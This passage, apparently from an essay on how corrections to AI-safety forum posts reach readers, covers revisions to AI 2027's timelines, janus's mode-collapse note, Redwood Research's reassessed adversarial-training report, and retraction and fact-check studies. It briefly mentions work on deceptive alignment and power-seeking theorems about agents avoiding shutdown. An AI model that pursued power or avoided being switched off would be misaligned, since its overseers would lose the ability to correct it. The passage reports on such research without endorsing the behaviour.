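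In August the authors made their timelines slightly shorter again, but changed the method more than the dates. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that forecasting from time horizons has "huge weaknesses". Nobody knows which horizon an automated coder needs, and strong disagreements about superexponential growth can lead to vastly different predictions. Titotal had made much the same criticism 14 months earlier. The authors kept their view of the curve, but wanted the forecast to depend less heavily on it.

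They now give the most weight to coding uplift, which is how many times faster AI makes software engineers at AI companies. They assume that the part of the uplift above 1 doubles at a steady rate, and this is the same kind of quantity that the buggy code should have averaged. Kokotajlo estimates an uplift of 2 today, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 for an automated coder. The part above 1 therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and puts the automated coder in spring 2028.

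A third method uses the leading AI company's revenue. All three methods gave similar dates, which Kokotajlo took as a reason for more confidence. The authors acknowledged that they might have chosen settings that confirmed their existing views, and that Lifland had seen a simplified uplift model's results before choosing his settings.

### Dated forecasts and a fixed story

The authors date their forecasts and leave the old ones online, so readers can check what they believed at each stage. Comparing the forecasts takes care, though, because the milestone and the assumptions have changed. The first forecast was for a superhuman coder. The later ones are for an automated coder, a somewhat easier milestone, which is reached when the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using the AI. Since August 2026, the forecasts have also assumed that AI development goes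 as fast as technically possible. The authors admitted that they had been unclear about this assumption, and that some of them had been making it while their published material implied the opposite.

Copies of a dated update can also differ without notice. In the August update on the project's blog, Lifland and colleagues say the best Chinese models are about seven months behind the best American ones. In the LessWrong copy, they say four months and add that the true gap may be larger. Neither copy includes the other figure.

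The authors can't revise the AI 2027 story to match their new forecasts, because they measure real events against it. Kokotajlo writes down a detailed future, waits, checks whether events are roughly following it, and then estimates how fast they are moving compared with the story. According to the AI Futures Project's list of posts, he and Lifland published a separate grading of the predictions for 2025 on 12 February 2026. In April they put real progress at roughly 65% of the story's pace, and in August at 70–90%. The two figures aren't quite comparable, because they had dropped some of the older predictions by August. They also marked a passage for mid-2026 as more of a miss, since China had not, as far as they could tell, merged its AI projects into one national effort.

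The AI 2027 authors say that their scenario went viral and their timelines model didn't, so most of their corrections are in the part that fewer people read. Even careful readers mistook the title for a forecast. Zvi wrote in *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*, his response to titotal's critique, that Kokotajlo had moved his median from 2027 to 2028 because of events since publication. Kokotajlo had announced that change in February 2025, two months before the scenario came out.

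On 22 November 2025 the authors added a dated paragraph to the scenario's website, stating that they don't know when AGI will be built, that 2027 was their most likely year at the time of publication, and that their medians were "somewhat longer". The paragraph gives no years for those medians but links to another page for details. Listing the current medians would tell visitors more, but the authors would have to change them with every update. The note at the top of the January post, for example, still directs readers to the April 2026 forecasts, which the authors replaced in August.

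## Who saw the corrections: copies, summaries and later citations

No published figures seem to show how many readers of a corrected post on LessWrong or the Alignment Forum also saw the correction. The evidence has to come from how the sites alert people, when people tend to read, how they vote, and what later copies and citations contain. AI 2027 has most of its corrections in a part that its writers know fewer people read, but most people who write forum posts don't have even that much information.

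### Who hears about an edit

LessWrong's front page ranks recent posts by karma and age, using the same formula as the news site Hacker News. An edit changes neither, so a corrected post moves down the page as fast as before. The front page also has a Recent Discussion section, which LessWrong describes as a purely time-based feed of new comments. Even a one-line comment can therefore bring a five-year-old post back to readers' attention, which rewriting the post can't do.

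The alerts that people sign up for also cover new posts and comments. In June 2024, LessWrong's feed for followers showed new posts and comments by the people they followed, plus the comments those people were answering. The Effective Altruism Forum, which runs on the same code, notifies people who subscribe to a post about replies to it and people who subscribe to an author about new posts. Readers can also subscribe to a topic. In *LessWrong email subscriptions?*, a user quotes the button's label as "Get notifications when posts are added to this tag."

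All of these alerts go out only when somebody publishes something new. An author who also publishes something about a correction, as janus did with a follow-up post in 2022 and Turner did with a comment in 2023, therefore reaches people who would have missed the edit. If Redwood Research had only added its header note, people who read the report in May would have had no reason to look at it again.

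In *New versions of posts in Map and Territory*, the developer who built LessWrong's public version history hoped the site would eventually notify subscribers when an author published a major new version. There is no public sign that the team ever built this. The version history was also meant to let people link to a fixed version of an article. Such a link would show exactly what someone had cited, but readers who followed it would see the uncorrected text unless the page also pointed to the newer version.

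An Effective Altruism Forum user improved a post and added a bounty after it had already been on the front page, then had to publish a second post to tell people about the changes. The user suggested giving authors a few credits to return improved posts to the front page, but worried that old comments would stop making sense and that authors might use edits to back out of points they had made. Someone replied suggesting a trial period of about a week, during which the site would mark a post as new and likely to change substantially, before the author published the final version. Few of the corrections in the cases here would have fit within that period.

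Old posts sometimes return to the front page without the author's help. When LessWrong tested an automatic recommendation system, about half of the posts it suggested were more than a month old, though the older ones seemed to get fewer clicks. Anyone who clicked would have seen the current text, with any note the author had added.

Email is harder to correct. LessWrong emails its curated posts to 30,000 subscribers, and usually more than half open the message, so over 15,000 people may see one. Ben Pace chose janus's post for curation while he still thought it was about RLHF, so the email probably went out under the wrong title, though the list may have been smaller in 2022. A commenter in the thread about email subscriptions disliked digests because people might believe a post's title and disregard its caveats.

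Most LessWrong readers browse without logging in. According to an answer in *Does someone have a guesstimate of the ratio of lurkers to posters*, the site had about 40,000 logged-out users in a typical week, 4,000 logged-in users and 400 commenters. People need an account to subscribe to authors, so on-site alerts could have reached at most about one weekly reader in eleven.

### Early and late readers

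An alert matters most if people read a post early and don't come back. This was the usual pattern on the Effective Altruism Forum from its launch in September 2014 to the end of 2016, when most posts got nearly all their traffic within a period of between one day and a little over a week. A few general introductions did much better, including one that averaged about 50 views a day for over a year. The five most-read posts accounted for about a tenth of the site's traffic in December 2016.

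Comparable figures for LessWrong don't seem to be public. *LessWrong analytics (February 2009 to January 2017)* gives totals of 52.2 million pageviews and 19.7 million visits and lists the most-read posts, but it doesn't show how a post's readership changes over time. If readership on LessWrong follows the same pattern as on the other forum, nearly every correction appeared after most of the original readers had seen the post. The table shows how long each post was up before it had a notice at the top.

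| Post | Time from publication to the notice at the top |
|---|---|
| janus on mode collapse | 11 days |
| Redwood Research on its injury classifier | at least 4 months |
| *AI 2027* (paragraph about the authors' medians) | 7 months |
| Wentworth and Lorell on deterministic latents | 10 to 12 months |
| Kokotajlo on soft takeoff | over a year |
| Turner on power-seeking (2023 warning) | almost 3½ years |
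| Yudkowsky's essay on wishes (clarification) | over 16 years |

janus was by far the quickest, and even 11 days is longer than most posts on the Effective Altruism Forum stayed busy. The author who called on EA leaders to sound the alarm about AI did better, since the post and its retraction both date from the first ten days of April 2022.

SEADS, a group of volunteer data analysts, found in *Analyzing view metrics on the EA Forum* that the median time a person spent on a post in a day was 60 seconds from February 2020 to March 2021. At 250 words a minute, the typical visitor would read Redwood's header note and a little of the summary, but would not reach the second note, in which the team withdraws some of its conceptual claims, or the note that Turner placed halfway down his post in July 2021.

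Only 6,159 of the forum's 14,643 posts had a recorded view during the 14 months. Among those, the median was 28 views, and the top 5% got about half of the total. A correction to a typical old post may therefore have a few dozen readers a year.

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that 80% of a post's readers arrive before the correction, that a follow-up post reaches a quarter of them, and that 90% of later readers notice the note at the top. The reach of the correction is then

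0.8 × 0.25 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.38.

Without the follow-up, the note would reach only 18% of readers. If people keep finding the post and only 30% of readers come early, the note alone reaches 63% and the follow-up adds less than 8 percentage points. So most of the effort should go into a follow-up if people will read the post once and forget it, and into the note if they will keep finding it. Turner's post and Yudkowsky's essay are probably posts that people keep finding, because people still cite them years later.

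### Votes on originals and follow-ups

Karma is the only public number for roughly comparing an original with its follow-up. Later listings give both scores in two cases. Redwood Research's reassessment matched the karma of the report it criticised, while janus's follow-up got 71 points and the original got 295.

The difference makes sense because the Redwood post contained new results and lessons for anyone planning a similar project, which gave people who had never seen the first report a reason to read it. janus's follow-up mostly repeated the header note, so people who had opened the original after the correction gained nothing by voting for the follow-up too.

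Karma is also a poor measure of readership. The most-viewed post on LessWrong between 2009 and 2017 was "Don't Get Offended", with 681,000 pageviews and a vote total of 32. A post about Advanced Placement exams had 107,000 pageviews and a total of 4. A commenter explained the figures for "Don't Get Offended" by its high Google ranking for its own title. People who arrive from a search engine rarely have an account to vote with.

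On the Effective Altruism Forum, votes and comments followed a post's early traffic much more closely than its later traffic. The ratio between janus's two scores therefore mostly compares the attention each post got in its first week. It is very weak evidence of how many people found either post through a search or a link in 2024. It also doesn't show how many of the 71 points came from people who had read the original, and a measure of reach would require that number.

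Comment counts are also a poor guide to how many people needed a correction, because a reader who accepts it has little to add. But comments can contain information that the correction lacks. Readers of janus's follow-up could learn from the comments how OpenAI had really trained the model.

Readers of Wentworth and Lorell's post on the false theorem could find the counterexample in the comments, but their post that relied on the theorem had nearly twice as much karma and carried no correction notice for most of a year.

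### Copies on other sites

Many people read copies of forum posts elsewhere, and a copy may not change when the original does. Four copies of the posts in these cases are on sites the forums don't run.

| Copy | Original | Includes the correction? |
|---|---|---|
| Conjecture's website | janus on mode collapse | yes, the new title and the note |
| BlueDot Impact's audio | Redwood Research's report | yes, in the text beside the recording |
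| AI Impacts' website | Kokotajlo on soft takeoff | no |
| Another website | Yudkowsky's essay on wishes | no |

Two of the four included the correction, but the sample is tiny, and the date of the copy seems to matter more than the copyist's care. BlueDot Impact's *High-Stakes Alignment via Adversarial Training [Redwood Research Report]* opens its description with the team's admission that the tone was overly positive, so the text must have been copied after the reassessment in September 2022. AI Impacts must have copied Kokotajlo's post between his two edits, since its copy includes only the first. A copy made two years later would have included his admission of the mistake.

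The 19-minute BlueDot recording is the only one of the four made for a course. It was made for students of AI Safety Fundamentals, who may have had no other contact with the project. They can read the warning before they start listening. But the description also keeps the team's sentence about progress towards techniques that may reduce deceptive alignment, and it ends before the section with the second note. The words "latest post" will still refer to the September 2022 post even if Redwood publishes more.

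Conjecture's copy of *Mysteries of mode collapse* shows the original date, 8 November 2022, directly above a correction that janus wrote on 19 November. In the correction, janus mentions discovering OpenAI's side note "just today". Readers of this copy will reasonably conclude that janus knew about the error on the day of publication, and may wonder why the body of the post says otherwise. Dating the correction would have prevented this confusion.

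GreaterWrong, by contrast, mirrors the current text of posts. For instance, its copy of the LessWrong FAQ includes a subscriber count from January 2025, added years after the FAQ first appeared. When a mirrored post has no correction notice, as with the resampling theorem post in June 2026, the authors most likely hadn't written one.

Links and newsletters also preserve old titles. On the earlier version of LessWrong, a renamed post kept its old address alongside the new one. "How to Be Happy", for example, collected pageviews at an address that still contained its former title, "The Science of Happiness". Shah's newsletter still includes the word "Provably" from Turner's old title.

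Before the post was published, janus had been telling people about the mistaken claim for months, and Scott Alexander had written about janus's experiments with random numbers in a blog essay. People who heard the claim this way would see a note on the post only if they later read it.

### Nine later citations

The sample below contains nine posts, comments, papers and articles that refer to a corrected post, or to the project behind it, after the correction. Four come from the list of links under janus's follow-up on GreaterWrong, and five from searches for later discussion of the cases.

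| What the later work does | Number |
|---|---|
| Notes or reflects the correction | 7 |
| Cites something that the correction doesn't affect | 1 |
| Repeats the old claim | 1 |

These numbers make the corrections look much more widely seen than they were. The first four works are in the sample because they link to janus's follow-up, so their authors must have known about it. Without them, the counts are three, one and one. Seven of the nine works concern janus's post, and none concerns the posts by Kokotajlo, Barnett, Yudkowsky, or Wentworth and Lorell. People who repeat an old claim often don't link to its source, so a search for citations tends to miss them.

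The four linked works are three posts and a comment, published between November 2022 and February 2025. The earliest is Conjecture's review of its first eight months, which came out four days after *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*. The review had 180 karma in the listing, far more than the update, and some of its readers may have found the correction through it. Conjecture's March 2023 test also belongs in the first group, because it treats text-davinci-002 as a fine-tuned model and uses a different model to represent RLHF.

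In a 2023 LessWrong thread, one reader repeated the old claim and another corrected it. The first wrote that RLHF gives models unintuitive expectations about the world, citing janus's work on mode collapse. The second answered that janus had studied a fine-tuned model, so the post was evidence that fine-tuning can produce strange output, and "not evidence about what RLHF does". The second reader called the method FeedME, OpenAI's own name for it. That name isn't in janus's note, so they had learned it elsewhere.

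The first reader disagreed and replied that the post's section on earlier work has examples of RLHF causing mode collapse. This was fair, because in the note janus also says that RLHF seems to cause mode collapse, and gives two examples. One is the model that ended every story at a wedding party. The other comes from OpenAI's research on summaries, where a model trained too hard against a reward model wrote every summary to the same template, with the same spelling mistakes. Both models had much more of this training than a company would want in a product, so they are weak evidence about ordinary RLHF. The phrase "not evidence about what RLHF does" was right about janus's main experiments but too strong for the post as a whole.

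The exchange also suggests that corrections can spread on a forum through replies. The reader who cited the post either hadn't seen the note or had drawn a different lesson from it, and another person had to object. That works when the old claim appears where informed people read the comments. Someone who repeats it in a private document or a talk is less likely to be corrected.

Astral Codex Ten's article about the Alex Rider project also belongs in the first group, with a reservation. It gives the new verdict, that the team failed to build an unbeatable classifier, and includes some of Ziegler's explanations. But it keeps the old reading of the best result, the increase from 13 minutes to 26. It comments "That's progress" and doesn't mention Ziegler's doubts about that gain.

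The one unaffected citation is in *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad, 2024), a philosophy paper that appeared 18 months after Turner added his 2023 warning to the forum post. Thorstad calls the theorem by Turner and colleagues one of the most recent and detailed available, and criticises the published 2021 paper, which predates the warning. The warning doesn't undermine his citation, because Turner still stood by the narrow technical claims and Thorstad disputes what people conclude from them.

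Some of Thorstad's objections are close to Turner's own second thoughts. Like Turner, he distinguishes the reward function used to train a system from whatever the system learns to pursue internally, and thinks it is a mistake to assume that a model trained by reinforcement learning learns the optimal policy. He also complains that the theorems make almost no assumptions about the people who design AI systems. He thinks that showing any good reward function can be rearranged into many bad ones proves at most that designers need to use some judgement. He points out that an agent that keeps its options open and avoids being switched off is a long way from one that takes power from humanity.

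So Thorstad, a critic, and Turner, the lead author, reached overlapping conclusions in two different literatures. Someone who follows the theorems through academic papers may find Thorstad's arguments without learning that Turner had doubts of his own, while forum readers may see Turner's doubts but miss the arguments about designers. A link in either direction would be easy to add.

The count excludes two other works on mode collapse because neither clearly cites janus. *Detecting Mode Collapse in Language Models via Narration* (2024) compares 4,374 stories by three OpenAI models and finds that successive versions of GPT-3 increasingly suffered from mode collapse. Its abstract attributes this to overfitting "during alignment", which covers both RLHF and instruction tuning. *Generative AI mode collapse*, on Gwern's site, also names both. It adds that so many developers have trained on ChatGPT's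 output that even models without RLHF now imitate its habits, which resembles the suggestion that text-davinci-002 had copied its habits from earlier models. Both accounts would still hold after janus's correction. By then, the idea that extra training narrows a model's output was common knowledge, and people could discuss it without the post or its note.

### Second-hand readers of AI 2027

*AI 2027* had the widest gap between the number of people who read a work and the number who saw its corrections. Its site had about 5 million visitors and 10 million pageviews in 2025, compared with 4.2 million visitors and 22 million pageviews for all of LessWrong. The average of two pages per visitor suggests that many people read some of the story and never opened the technical appendix where the authors marked most of their changes. In November, the authors added a better-placed paragraph to the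 scenario's website, but by then it had received more than seven months of publicity.

The organisation that runs LessWrong and built the *AI 2027* website estimates that around 100 million people have read or watched articles, videos and social media posts about the scenario, or about 20 people for every visitor to the site. The estimate is rough, and the organisation published it while asking for donations, so it had a reason to choose a high figure. But the two most popular videos alone had about 9 million and 4 million views. Corrections to *AI 2027* don't change the videos other people have made about it.

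The press coverage includes many hundreds of stories in more than a dozen languages. Nobody seems to have counted how many gave 2027 as the authors' own forecast, how many were published after the authors moved their dates, or how many have since been amended. The authors found several articles that misreported the change, and wrote their January 2026 clarification in response.

Those stories would be difficult to sort into the same three groups, because some were right or wrong regardless of the corrections. A journalist who wrote in April 2025 that the scenario has a superhuman coder arriving in March 2027 was right, and still is. One who wrote that the authors expected this to happen in 2027 was already wrong, since Kokotajlo's and Lifland's medians were both later. Only reports of the medians themselves went out of date, and a newspaper reader has no easy way to learn that the authors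 have since moved them later and then earlier again.

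## How often corrections reach readers in science and the news

Nine later citations are far too few to show how often corrections to forum posts reach readers. Researchers have counted thousands of later citations of journal papers, and smaller studies cover Wikipedia, newspapers and social media. None of these settings works quite like LessWrong, where an author can edit the only live copy of a post and critics comment directly beneath it, so each rate needs some adjusting before it can be applied to a forum.

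### Citations to retracted papers

When a journal retracts a paper, it publishes a notice to tell readers not to rely on the paper, and usually marks the paper too. Often someone other than the author decides to retract. Heesen, Fritsak and colleagues (2026), in *Integrity in Radiation Oncology Research*, reviewed 108 retracted papers. Authors alone had issued 22 of the notices, and 84 of the papers were retracted for misconduct. Forum authors withdraw their own posts, mostly because of honest mistakes.

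In *Continued use of retracted papers*, Hsiao and Schneider (2022) searched about two million open-access articles for sentences citing any of 7,813 retracted papers from PubMed, an index of biomedical research. They counted only citations made after the calendar year of the retraction, to give authors time to learn of it, which left 13,252 sentences. To see whether the citing article acknowledged the retraction, they looked for words such as "retracted" or "withdrawn" within five sentences of the citation, or for a citation of the retraction notice. They checked the matches by hand because such words can have other meanings in biomedical papers, as in "withdrawal symptoms".

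Only 722 of the late citations, or 5.4%, acknowledged the retraction. A search for particular words can miss an acknowledgement phrased differently, and some of the other citing authors may have known about the retraction but not thought it worth mentioning. But if a paper didn't mention the retraction, people who read only that paper wouldn't learn about it, whether or not its authors knew.

Hsiao and Schneider also collected rates from earlier studies, which vary enormously.

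| Retracted work | Late citations that acknowledge the retraction |
|---|---|
| 54 papers on a radiology method | 1.1% (6 of 559) |
| 265 papers in a medical database | 4.1% (204 of 4,917) |
| 46 psychology papers | 16% (21 of 131) |
| Two papers on Covid-19 | 47.5% (95 of 200) |
| Andrew Wakefield's paper linking a vaccine to autism, 2005–2010 | 38.2% (123 of 322) |
| The same paper, 2011–2018 | 71.7% (360 of 502) |

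The high rates come from scandals that most people in the field had heard about. *The Lancet* retracted part of Wakefield's paper in 2004 and all of it in 2010. The acknowledgement rate nearly doubled after the full retraction, though the case's growing notoriety may explain the increase just as well as the stronger notice does. Regular readers of a small forum see the same arguments, so an error in a much-discussed post may become common knowledge more easily than an error in one of several thousand biomedical papers, but this doesn't help with errors in obscure posts.

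Retraction seems to make people cite a paper less. Mohasel Arjomandi (2026), in *Do links to retracted papers predict future retractions?*, compared 11,788 papers retracted between 2000 and 2021 with unretracted papers from the same journals and years. Before they were retracted, the papers received about 1.3 times as many citations as the unretracted ones. The ratio fell to 0.66 in the year after retraction and 0.47 in the year after that.

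Another recent result conflicts with this. Retraction Watch, a news site that covers retractions, reported it in April 2026 under the headline *Black marks on published papers don't change citation rates, new study finds*. According to the site's summary, the data included monthly citations for 151 papers that journals had retracted or given another editorial notice. The sample is much smaller and mixes retractions with other notices, which may have less effect.

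Most retracted papers attract few citations of any kind a year or more after retraction. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (2026) used a random sample of 400 papers from about 53,000 that journals had retracted at least two years earlier. Of the 397 found in a citation index, 212 had at least one such late citation. The median was one, but a single paper had 637 of the 2,210 late citations. If forum posts follow this pattern, corrections matter most for the few posts that people keep citing, such as Turner's on power-seeking.

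Missing retraction labels can't be the main reason people keep citing these papers. In the radiation oncology review, 101 of the 108 papers had a watermark showing the retraction, yet the median paper was later cited once as evidence. People can cite a paper from a saved file or somebody else's reference list without opening the journal's page. Forum readers can likewise cite a post from memory, and a header note helps only those who open the post.

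Language models also learn from old copies. The same researchers searched peS2o, a collection of academic papers in AI training data, for 38,422 retracted papers and estimated that it contains about a third of them. For 115 of the 145 confirmed matches they checked (79%), the collection didn't mention the retraction anywhere. A header note is more likely to be copied than a journal's separate notice because it is part of the post's text, but copies made before the note was added, such as AI Impacts' copy of Kokotajlo's post, lack it.

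### Wikipedia, where anyone can edit

Wikipedia is more like a forum than a journal is, because people edit its articles in place and visitors normally see only the current version. Shi, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Persistence of Retracted Papers on Wikipedia*, found 1,181 citations of retracted papers in the English edition. In 28.4% of them, the article already mentioned the retraction when an editor added the citation. The other 71.6% needed repair, mostly because the journal retracted the paper after an editor cited it.

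Shi and colleagues counted a citation as repaired only if editors removed it or put a warning in the main text, where an ordinary reader would see it, rather than just in the reference list. By this standard, the problem citations lasted a median of 3.68 years. Retraction Watch's report on the study, *Some Wikipedia citations to retracted papers persist for years, study finds*, gives medians of 228 days in the physical sciences, 1,846 days in the health sciences and 2,720 days in the life sciences.

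Wikipedia articles that cited retracted papers without mentioning the retraction had more than 250 million page views by October 2024, although many of those visitors would never have read the sentence citing the paper. Editors corrected these citations faster when a program called RetractionBot had flagged them. They were slower when the paper had many academic citations, perhaps because people hesitate to challenge a source that looks authoritative.

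Any Wikipedia editor can make the repair, but nobody is responsible for it, and most editors don't know that a journal has retracted the paper. On the forums, usually only a post's author will fix the text, but a commenter often tells them about the error directly. This should make forum corrections faster, and janus's correction took 11 days, much less than Wikipedia's median.

The forums compare less well on posts that depend on a corrected post. Wentworth and Lorell wrote both the corrected post and the one that depended on it, yet they left the dependent post unmarked for most of a year. An author who relied on somebody else's post may never hear that it has changed. A forum version of RetractionBot would be fairly easy to build, since the software already lists the posts that link to a given post. It could alert their authors when that post gains a header note.

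### From complaint to correction

Scott Maier, a journalism professor, studied factual errors reported to ten daily newspapers. In *Our process for online corrections needs serious correcting* (2009), he wrote that 97% of the errors went uncorrected. Yet in surveys, most US newspaper editors and reporters believed that a correction "always" follows a detected error. Earlier in 2009, the *Washington Post*'s ombudsman had found a backlog of hundreds of correction requests, a few of them from 2004.

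There is little newer evidence. Researchers at Arizona State University's News Co/Lab looked for studies of news corrections online and found few (*Journalism corrections in theory and practice*, 2019). They also write that corrected stories never reach as many people as the originals. This is plausible, and many journalists would agree, but the researchers give no measurement.

PubPeer is a website where scientists and others can publicly raise complaints about published papers. In *The Challenges of Scientific Publishing*, a journal's editor-in-chief cites a 2023 study of more than 17,000 papers reported there, of which 21.5% were later corrected. The share that needed a correction and didn't get one is lower than the remaining 78.5%, because some of the complaints must have been mistaken or trivial.

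PubPeer is closer to a forum, since anyone can read a complaint there even if nobody acts on it. But its comments are on a different site from the paper, while LessWrong's are on the same page as the post.

The forum cases can't give a rate comparable to the 97% or the 78.5%, because the author responded in some way in every case. Even these authors didn't make some easy fixes. For example, janus never added the 36% figure that two commenters had checked.

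### What an admission costs

An experiment by Freitag, Gochee and colleagues, in *The Corrections Dilemma*, shows a reason for newspapers to avoid admitting mistakes. They showed 2,862 people in the United States an imitation Twitter feed that included a post by the Canadian broadcaster CBC about a Canadian who had supposedly become an executioner for the Islamic State. The story was based on a real one that CBC later retracted.

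The researchers then showed each participant a second feed, chosen at random, in which CBC retracted the story, another user questioned it, both happened, or neither did. Among those who saw neither message, 63.3% thought the claim was somewhat or very accurate. The share was 53.2% after the other user's doubts and 19.0% after CBC's retraction.

The table shows the effects on two four-point scales, compared with people who saw neither message.

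| Second feed | Accuracy of beliefs | Trust in CBC |
|---|---|---|
| CBC's retraction | +0.86 | −0.11 |
| Another user's doubts | +0.16 | −0.06 |
| Both, CBC first | +0.68 | −0.17 |
| Both, the other user first | +0.57 | −0.14 |

If CBC retracts after a critic has already spoken, its audience's beliefs become much more accurate, but trust in CBC falls by roughly another 0.1 points. A forum author faces the same tradeoff after a critical comment. Lifland described something similar when he worried that a disclaimer would lead outsiders to dismiss his forecast.

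The loss of trust was small, though. In standardised terms, the retraction changed beliefs more than seven times as much as it changed trust. Freitag and colleagues tested just one story, from an outlet that Americans don't know well, and measured trust soon afterwards, so they don't know how it changes over months.

Corrections may hurt an author's reputation less on LessWrong, or even improve it. Readers there may follow an author for years, and some openly reward corrections. A commenter congratulated the author who withdrew the call for an AI alarm, and Habryka praised Redwood for being able to say "oops". These are only anecdotes, and people who thought less of an author may have kept quiet. Ignoring criticism may also hurt an author more on a forum than it hurt CBC in the experiment, where the critic only asked why CBC had relied on such a source. Gillen and Harwood posted a counterexample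 that anybody could check, and Wentworth and Lorell would have looked much worse if they had ignored it.

### Comments beneath a false post

If an author doesn't correct a post, readers can still find corrections in the comments. Altay, Andı and colleagues (2025) tested how much such comments help in *The small effects of short user corrections on misinformation*. In March 2021 they showed 3,000 people in the UK, Brazil and India nine real Facebook posts about Covid-19, six of them false. One group saw only the posts. A second also saw a short comment from another user correcting each of four false posts, and a third saw the same comments with a link to a news organisation's fact-check.

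The comments made little difference. On a four-point scale, they lowered belief in the false posts and willingness to share them by 0.01 to 0.07 points in the UK, 0.07 to 0.11 in Brazil, and 0.07 to 0.17 in India. Most of these effects were not statistically significant. Adding a link to the fact-check didn't clearly help, although Facebook's preview showed its headline and source. There was little to correct in the UK, because people there hardly believed the false posts to begin with.

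The result is a poor guide to comments like Gillen and Harwood's. The Facebook comments were brief and came from strangers, while a good comment on the Alignment Forum may contain a full argument by someone whose work the reader knows. But forum comments are easier to miss. Participants in the experiment saw each correction directly under a short post, whereas a forum reader may have to get through several thousand words first, and many visitors leave after about a minute.

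Altay and colleagues expect more from corrections that the platform displays prominently. They mention Community Notes, where X users write corrections and other users' ratings decide which ones appear with the post. LessWrong's nearest equivalent is the critical review that it shows beside some winners of its annual review. Altay and colleagues also complain that professional fact-checks often arrive after much of the damage is done, and the same is probably true of a review written a year or more after the post.

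### How long a correction lasts

A correction's effect may fade even among people who see it. In eight experiments during the 2020 US election, Alexander Coppock and colleagues showed people false political claims, with or without a fact-check, and questioned them again later. They reported in the *British Journal of Political Science* that 66% of a fact-check's effect remained after a week and 50% after more than two weeks.

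The *Errata for Conceptual Replication of Four Key Findings about Factual Corrections*, on Coppock's website, corrects both figures. It reports that 48.9% of the effect remained after a week. The estimate after more than two weeks is 34.3%, but the data are compatible with anything from no effect to about three-quarters of the original one. Of the six claims the researchers followed for that long, a fact-check still had a detectable effect on only one.

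The published percentages came from an earlier draft, and nobody recalculated them when the analysis changed. A copying error in the code had also made the two-week effect look statistically significant. The errata list 18 corrections, including smaller ones to the reference list and the total number of participants. New entries go at the end, so entries that have already been cited keep their numbers. Forum authors who add several notes to a post could usefully do the same. Posting the errata on Coppock's website is less worth copying, because people who saved the article earlier, or who know the 66% from another paper, have little reason to look there.

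The participants were judging political claims, and alignment researchers may remember a correction in their own field for longer, especially if it affects their current work. If they forget at the same rate, though, the form of the correction matters a good deal, because people usually read a follow-up post once but can see a header note every time they return to the original. At that rate, the follow-up in the earlier invented example, which reached 20% of the post's readers, would after a week do about as much good as a fresh correction seen by 10%.
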